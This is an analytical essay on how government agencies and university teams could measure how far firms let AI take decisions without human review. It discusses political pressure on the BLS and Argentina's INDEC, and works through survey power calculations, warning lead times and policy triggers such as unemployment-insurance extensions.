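President Trump dismissed BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, saying she had manipulated the July jobs report, which showed weak growth and large downward revisions to the previous two months. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that he offered no evidence. Revisions are normal, because BLS publishes a first estimate and corrects it as late survey responses arrive.

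Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and BLS critic, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A career deputy ran the agency for the next year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined BLS in 2015. The vote covered dozens of nominees at once, so the narrow margin is little evidence of how senators viewed him. Erica Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, said she was much less worried about his appointment than she had been about Antoni's nomination.

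Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data since McEntarfer's dismissal. BLS has published job losses for some months in 2025 and 2026, as well as a jump in inflation. A few hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it released the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to her firing. A government that controlled the figures would presumably have prevented these releases. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change in methods, and that BLS will announce it in advance and publish the research behind it.

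| Episode | What the government did | Evidence that it altered published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2007–15 | Replaced the people who calculated inflation and fined rival forecasters | Strong, from online prices, provincial indexes and INDEC's own staff |
| Argentina, 2026 | Stopped new weights that INDEC was ready to use | None so far |
| United States, 2025–26 | Dismissed the BLS commissioner and disbanded advisory boards | None so far |

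The administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees, mostly career staff who work on policy, and unions argue that this would make them easier to replace with loyalists. Groshen fears that the administration will include statisticians, who don't make policy but produce figures that affect it. If it did, the people Matsumoto relies on to approve new methods would have less protection.

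BLS's capacity has already declined. Many experienced economists and statisticians left in the layoffs and resignations of 2025, and at the start of 2026 more than a third of the agency's senior posts were vacant. Most of the jobs it has advertised since are entry-level. To save money, the agency collected fewer prices for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During the 43-day government shutdown it couldn't collect data from households, so October 2025 has no official unemployment rate, the first such gap in the agency's history.

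Some of these problems began before the current administration. BLS was short of money for years under both parties, though the cut planned for 2027 would add to the problem. Response rates were also low in some surveys before McEntarfer's dismissal, such as the time-use survey in 2022. If distrust of the government leads more people to refuse to take part, the figures could get worse even if no official interferes with them.

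For academics who want agencies to add a question on AI delegation, the loss of the advisory boards may matter more than the change of commissioner. Before McEntarfer's dismissal, the administration disbanded boards that had advised BLS and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, on how to collect and analyse economic data. Researchers can still respond to public consultations or work with agency staff, as Bloom and Van Reenen did on management practices. But a consultation usually starts after an agency has written a draft, and a joint project requires a contact inside the agency. Experienced staff who might have taken up a suggestion have also left.

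### Two producers with different interests

A government that favours rapid AI deployment has a stake in what figures on delegation show. It might welcome a high rate of AI adoption, which looks like progress, but not a high rate of loan refusals that nobody reviews. It could keep the second figure from being collected without falsifying anything. In the United States, the White House's budget office approves survey questions, so it could refuse to approve one about unreviewed loan refusals. USDA's cancellation of its food security report shows that a department can also end a series it dislikes. AI companies have conflicts of interest too, since they want to impress investors without alarming regulators.

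Two separate series can help because the same pressure is unlikely to distort both in the same way. Suppose an agency and a university each estimate the share of refunds that AI decides without review:

| Year | Agency | University | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| 2 | 13% | 21% | 8 points |
| 3 | 13% | 30% | 17 points |

Both series show a small rise in the first two years, and the steady gap between them probably means that the university's sample contains too many AI enthusiasts. Something has changed in the third year. The university may have altered its sample, or the agency may have dropped a question under pressure. The gap doesn't show which series is wrong, but it gives people a reason to investigate.

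They would have much less evidence if the university had started in the third year. In Argentina, economists could combine price indexes from nine provinces, weighted so that the result closely matched INDEC's index before 2007. When the two indexes diverged after the takeover, economists knew the provincial one had been a good guide until then. No official series on delegation exists yet, so there is still time to establish the normal gap between official and independent figures before anyone has a reason to dispute them.

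The two producers also need to be independent of each other. Cavallo used INDEC's weights, which made the comparison fair and let him detect false prices. But an index built that way would also have inherited an outdated basket, so it couldn't have exposed a problem like the one in 2026. Funding can also create dependence. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, helped fund the American surveys on management practices and working from home, and a government that cut an official question on delegation could also refuse a grant for the academic survey. A private or foreign funder would be safer, though a survey of firms will never be as safe as Cavallo's project, because he only needed websites that anyone could visit.

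### Choosing the convenient figure

The main argument against a second series is that it lets each side choose the number it prefers. The OECD describes an ideal in which official statistics are "the neutral arbiters in political debate". If the agency reports that AI decides 13% of refunds and the university reports 30%, a minister will quote the first figure and a campaigner the second, and they may never discuss what to do.

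Carrillo (2026), in *La inflación acumulada con Milei sería 15 puntos mayor*, writing for a news site critical of Milei, reported that Argentina's total inflation since he took office would be 344.3% with the new weights, about 15 points more than the official figure. That means prices would have multiplied by about 4.44 instead of 4.29, so the price level would be only about 3.5% higher than the official index implies. The same calculation supports both Milei's opponents, who can quote the 15 points, and Caputo, who says there is practically no difference, fairly well.

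Ordinary people may handle biased official figures better than this suggests. In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues told Argentines that inflation was 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial source, then asked what they thought inflation was and would be. The official rate had been about ten percentage points below the unofficial ones. People who heard an official 10% gave similar answers to people who heard an unofficial 20%, and the same was true of an official 20% and an unofficial 30%. They corrected the government's figure for its usual bias rather than ignoring it or taking it at face value.

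The experiment only partly answers the objection. The researchers chose which source each person heard about, so it can't show which one people would have chosen themselves. Argentines also had unusually good reasons to get inflation right, because they had to negotiate rents and wages while prices rose by 15% to 30% a year. They could check any figure against their own shopping. Hardly anyone could do the same for a figure on AI delegation, such as how many loan applications AI refuses at other people's banks, so people would have little to go on except the two figures and their existing opinions of the government and the AI companies.

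Rival figures are less of a problem when everyone can see why they differ. In 2007 INDEC hid its changes, and outsiders needed years of price data to work out what they might be. In 2026 private consultancies knew which survey the shelved weights came from, and Río Negro's *Los números detrás de la renuncia de Marco Lavagna al Indec* describes how they recalculated inflation with the new method. If a university and an agency published different figures on AI delegation, they could make the difference just as easy to examine by asking at least one question in identical words and publishing how they chose their samples.

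## How much warning each route could give

A figure on AI delegation is useful as a warning only if it arrives while people can still respond and somebody with power acts on it. Independent measures are usually quicker, but official statistics may be more influential, so anyone choosing between them needs a way to weigh speed against influence.

### The value of a warning

An indicator's value is roughly:

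value = T × A × L − C

An indicator's expected net value is T × A × L − C, where T is the chance that it gives a warning in time, A is the chance that people then believe the warning and act on it, L is the loss they avoid by acting, and C is the indicator's cost. A quick survey that everyone ignores would therefore cost money without preventing any loss, as would a respected official figure that always comes too late.

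Suppose an independent measure has a 60% chance of giving a warning in time and an official one has a 30% chance. If they cost the same, the official one is worth more only if people are more than twice as likely to act on its warning. If they would act on the independent warning 10% of the time, they must act on the official one more than 20% of the time. If they would act on the independent warning at least half the time, the official one can't be worth more, because people would have to act on it more than 100% of the time.

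The difference in cost matters little here. Suppose an official series costs $1 million more than an independent one, and a timely response would save $1 billion. To justify the extra cost, the official figure's chance of prompting action would have to exceed the independent figure's by 1 / (0.3 × 1,000), or a third of a percentage point.

The formula also ignores false alarms. If Congress had acted on Katz and Krueger's first estimate of gig work, it would have responded to a change several times larger than the real one. An official figure is probably less likely to be badly wrong, but a mistake in one may do more harm because more people will act on it.

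### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the size of the Census Bureau's survey and the time it takes to add questions.

If AI systems make 2% of firms' decisions without case-by-case approval in January 2027 and the share doubles every year, it will reach 4% in January 2028, 8% in January 2029 and 16% in January 2030. If 16% is the level that worries people, and legislators need 18 months to pass and enforce a response, such as a rule that firms must keep staff who can take decisions back, they need a warning by July 2028, when the share is still below 6%.

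A university team starts a quarterly survey in July 2027. Each time, 1,500 firms answer a question about one recent decision, picked at random. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of firms that answer. The standard error of a change between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The team counts a rise as real if it is more than 1.96 times this. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference that big, up or down, about 5% of the time.

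| Survey | True share | Standard error (points) | Rise since July 2027 (points) | Standard error of the rise (points) | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 2.8% | 0.43 | – | – | – |
| October 2027 | 3.4% | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 13% |
| January 2028 | 4.0% | 0.51 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 42% |
| April 2028 | 4.8% | 0.55 | 1.9 | 0.70 | 79% |

The team has about a four in five chance of detecting the rise by April 2028, which would leave three months before the deadline. Researchers usually aim for that chance of detection when they plan a study.

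This is a best case, because it treats all 1,500 answers as equally informative. A real survey would have to give large firms more weight, since they make far more decisions. If weighting made the sample only as informative as 750 equally weighted answers, the chance of detecting the rise would be 50% in April and would not reach 78% until July, the deadline. The team could avoid this by surveying 3,000 firms, but a larger sample would not correct the bias if the firms that answer are unusually keen on AI.

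The official question takes longer. The Census Bureau starts drafting it in January 2027, takes 500 days, as it did last time, and publishes the first figure in May 2028. If 117,000 firms answer again, the standard error is only about 0.06 percentage points. But if the first figure is that AI makes 4% of decisions, readers can't tell whether the share was 2% a year earlier or has been 4% for years.

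The trend appears only with the second figure, in May 2029, ten months too late. A response that began then would take effect in November 2030, when AI would be making about 29% of decisions.

Even the May 2029 date depends on the Bureau repeating the question a year later. The U.S. Census Bureau expects to choose new supplement topics each year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A 5.27.2025* (2025). After its first AI supplement, it ran one on working from home before returning to AI. If another topic also came between two delegation supplements, the trend would appear in May 2030.

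The survey's wording also has to stay the same. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that on 19 October 2026 the Bureau began asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", a term required by an executive order, with a note that this used to be called AI. The note may prevent confusion, but this is the second change to the adoption question in a year, and it could cause another series break.

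A place in the survey's permanent core would make the official route much faster. The Bureau contacts about 200,000 firms every two weeks, so a 10% response rate would give it roughly 20,000 answers each time. If the Bureau kept to the same schedule as last time, fieldwork would start in late November 2027, and a yearly doubling would show up in the published results by about March 2028, slightly before the university could detect it. A place in the core is possible, since the Bureau asked in 2025 to add a core question about extreme weather that the Small Business Administration wanted. But the core AI questions it now plans cover generative AI and headcount, so a question on delegation seems more likely to start in a supplement.

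### Faster and slower growth

The result depends heavily on how fast delegation grows. A share of 2% in January 2027 would reach 16% after three doubling times, and the deadline for a warning is 18 months before that. The table gives the lead time for the same two surveys, measured from the publication of a detectable trend to that deadline.

| Delegation doubles every | It reaches 16% in | Warning needed by | Lead time from the university | Lead time from the Bureau's supplement |
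|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | July 2028 | January 2027 | None: 12 months late | None: 28 months late |
| 12 months | January 2030 | July 2028 | 3 months | None: 10 months late |
| 24 months | January 2033 | July 2031 | 27 months | 26 months |

If delegation doubles every six months, people need the warning on the day the example begins, so neither survey can help. If it doubles every two years, the Bureau publishes four figures before the deadline. The university then loses almost all of its head start, because a small sample takes longer to detect a slow rise.

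If delegation doubles about every 11 to 15 months, the university gives warning in time but the Bureau does not. If it doubles faster than that, both are late, and if it doubles more slowly, both are in time.

Someone might give the six-month case a 40% chance and the other two 30% each. The university would then have a 60% chance of being in time and the Bureau a 30% chance, ignoring the risk that the April survey misses the rise. The break-even calculation above uses these last two figures.

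The chance of very fast growth affects how much either survey is worth but not which is better. That depends on how likely yearly doubling is compared with slower growth. If slower growth were three times as likely as yearly doubling, people would need to be only a third more likely to act on the official figure than on the independent one for the two surveys to be worth the same.

### What AI forecasts imply

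Forecasters mostly predict what AI will be able to do, which is only a loose guide to how quickly firms will hand decisions to it. One of the fastest recent forecasts is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It predicts that 2027 will probably bring AI researchers so capable that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

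Their main reason was METR's review of Anthropic, published five days earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even the most aggressive of the group's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. This is a reason to take fast growth seriously and not to put much trust in any one model of it.

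Other people read the same evidence more cautiously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length are more than 30 times as high.

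In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower AI progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Todd and Naam could both be right, because AI can beat forecasts on tests while people still struggle to use it for messy work. Naam's evidence is probably the better guide to delegation, since firms delegate real work.

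Firms also take time to change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

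Official figures give a rough idea of how fast AI adoption is growing, but they don't measure delegation. Among American firms with at least 250 employees, Willison shows the share using AI rising from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. At that rate it would double in about 19 months, which is slow enough for the official supplement to give warning in time. Delegation may grow faster, because a share that starts at 2% has more room to double. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has grown far faster than adoption among these firms.

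Doubling every one to two years therefore seems a reasonable guess for ordinary firms. But if AI that can do all white-collar work arrives as soon as Lifland and colleagues think it might, we could infer little from firms' past behaviour.

### Who would act on a warning

An official figure is most likely to lead to action when a law requires a specific response once the figure reaches a certain level, because no politician then has to notice the figure or agree with it. Unemployment insurance in the United States works this way. Under a 1970 law, a state must extend benefits when its insured unemployment rate, based on the number of people claiming benefits, averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

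*Conformity Requirements for State UI Laws*, a Department of Labor summary, explains that workers who have used up their regular benefits can get up to 13 more weeks. States may adopt a second trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which can add another seven weeks. The federal government pays half the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

A trigger like this can still fail if its statistic is flawed. The policy brief *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* describes how this happened during the pandemic. The insured rate counts only people on regular benefits, so it fell as people ran out of those and moved to extended benefits. The programme could then switch off even if the number of people claiming benefits hadn't changed. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) had already found that triggers based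 on the total rate would cover substantially more of the people whose regular benefits had run out.

A law based on AI delegation could go wrong in a similar way if its statistic counted only decisions that AI had taken over from employees, because the statistic would miss new firms that had used AI from the start.

Official figures lose much of their advantage when acting on them requires a new decision. After the Great Recession, Congress let extended unemployment aid end even though up-to-date official figures showed that unemployment was still high. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, calculates that 27 more states would have offered extended benefits in 2014 if the aid had continued until each state's unemployment rate fell to 6%. Similarly, the official food insecurity rate had been rising when Congress cut SNAP in July 2025.

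New proposals for AI also use unemployment as the trigger. Kumaresan (2026) reports in *AI Tax Coming?* on a draft bill from Senator Brian Schatz that would start an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters in a row. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes stronger measures as unemployment rises from about 5% to 10% and beyond, and would also have governments track wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income. None of these indicators would show that a bank had kept all its loan officers but let AI decide the loans.

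Legislators could not base such a trigger on an official delegation figure soon, because they would first need several years of data to choose a sensible threshold. Congress might also hesitate to tie a legal duty to the Census Bureau's business survey results, which the bureau releases as "experimental" data. It would probably be even more reluctant to use a university's survey.

Independent findings can still change minds quickly. METR published its report after an 11-week investigation, and Lifland and colleagues rewrote their forecasts within a week. Mowshowitz complains that people should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. They waited for METR, which suggests that independence matters to them. But forecasters are easy to persuade. By then President Trump had already disagreed with calls from within the industry to slow down, and another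 report seems unlikely to have changed his mind.

It therefore seems plausible that an official figure written into law would be more than twice as likely to prompt action as an independent one. The evidence is much weaker for an official figure without such a law.

### Acting without a count

Some people doubt that a lack of measurement is holding policy back. In *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, Evermore (2026) argues that governments needn't know the scale or pace of job losses before they act. She points out that jobseekers are already struggling to find work. If unemployment insurance needs repair, a new survey might only give legislators an excuse to wait.

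This argument is convincing for policies that would help no matter what AI does. Anthropic agrees in part, since its framework includes steps for almost any scenario. One is investment accounts that would give people a financial stake in the economy. Anthropic wants to start these accounts before any disruption is visible because the money needs time to grow.

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organisation GovAI, warns that governments could waste resources by overreacting or leave workers without support by preparing too little. GovAI therefore recommends both better measurement and policies that can expand or shrink with AI's effects. Adjusting policies this way requires measuring those effects.

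The case for measuring first is stronger for delegation than for job losses. Unemployment insurance helps people who lose their jobs for any reason, but requiring a person to approve every refund would cost shops money and might achieve nothing, especially if the person only clicked "approve". Before imposing such a rule, legislators would want to know where delegation was spreading and whether firms could reverse it.

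Evermore's argument points to preparing the response in advance, which could help more than a faster survey. In the example, people needed 18 months to respond, but they might need only six if they had already drafted the law and agreed on the threshold. With yearly doubling, the deadline would then move to July 2029, so the Bureau's trend in May 2029 would be in time. Even if delegation doubled every six months, the university could detect the rise in January 2028, just early enough for a six-month response.

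### Three orders of work

People with limited time could start by pressing the Census Bureau to add a question. They could instead run their own survey and approach the Bureau only after finding a trend. Or they could test a question in their own survey, offer it to the Bureau as soon as it works, and keep the survey going.

The table applies these options to the example. The last column assumes that delegation doubles every two years, and the others assume it doubles every year. The Bureau has run its supplements over the winter, so a question that isn't in draft by about January has to wait for the following year.

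| Order of work | University's trend | First official figure | Official trend | Official trend, with two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official first | None | May 2028 | May 2029 | May 2029 |
| Independent first, then approach the Bureau | April 2028 | May 2030 | May 2031 | May 2032 |
| Test a question, then offer it | April 2028 | May 2029 | May 2030 | May 2030 |

If delegation doubles every year, going to the Bureau first produces no trend before the July 2028 deadline, while the other two orders produce one in April. If delegation doubles every two years, the university can't detect the rise until April 2029. A team that waits until then to approach the Bureau gets an official trend in May 2032, ten months after the July 2031 deadline, although its own survey would have given a warning in time. The other two orders produce an official trend more than a year before the deadline.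 Offering the Bureau a tested question produces that trend a year later than going to the Bureau first, but the team can approach the Bureau after its October 2027 survey, without waiting to detect a rise.

A group that could do everything at once would have the university's trend in April 2028 and a precise official figure in May, both before the deadline. But it would submit its official question to the Bureau untested.

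The official dates are optimistic in all three cases, because they assume the U.S. Census Bureau agrees straight away. In the past, an official survey has sometimes followed the academic one by as much as six years. Testing a question first might make the Bureau more likely to agree, since it takes test results into account. It probably wouldn't save much time, because the Bureau would still run its own interviews and most of the delay last time came from other steps.

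Asking the Bureau early also takes little effort. The Bureau invited comments on its plans for the survey in December 2024 and received none, according to the request it sent to the White House budget office the following May. A short, well-prepared submission with test results would have been the only comment, although an agency that wants a question added may have more influence than any member of the public.

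Published cost figures are incomplete. The $1.3 million a year for the food security survey is the best guide to what an official supplement might cost, although that survey used household interviews rather than online business forms. The Bureau also counts the time that firms spend answering. Its first AI supplement took about ten minutes, so 117,000 responses would take 19,500 hours. The university's four surveys a year would take about 1,000 hours if each response took as long.

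Academic teams tend to publish the names of their funders rather than their budgets. Yotzov and colleagues received money from a British research council, an American foundation and a Stanford programme, and worked with economists at three central banks, including the Atlanta Fed. Adding a delegation question to a survey like theirs would probably cost much less than running a new one. Their sample of nearly 6,000 executives is four times the size of the one in the example, but it covers four countries, so the sample for any one country would be much smaller.

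Pursuing official statistics first would cost advocates the least if BLS paid, but BLS has suggested that people who want new questions on its time-use survey sponsor them. A team already running an independent survey could offer BLS a tested question at little extra cost. It would mainly need to interview a few dozen people, as the Cornell researchers did, and write to BLS. The larger expense is keeping the independent survey running after BLS agrees to add the question, when funders may think the job is done. In the example with yearly doubling, a team that stopped in January 2028 would miss the April survey, the first with a good chance of detecting the rise.
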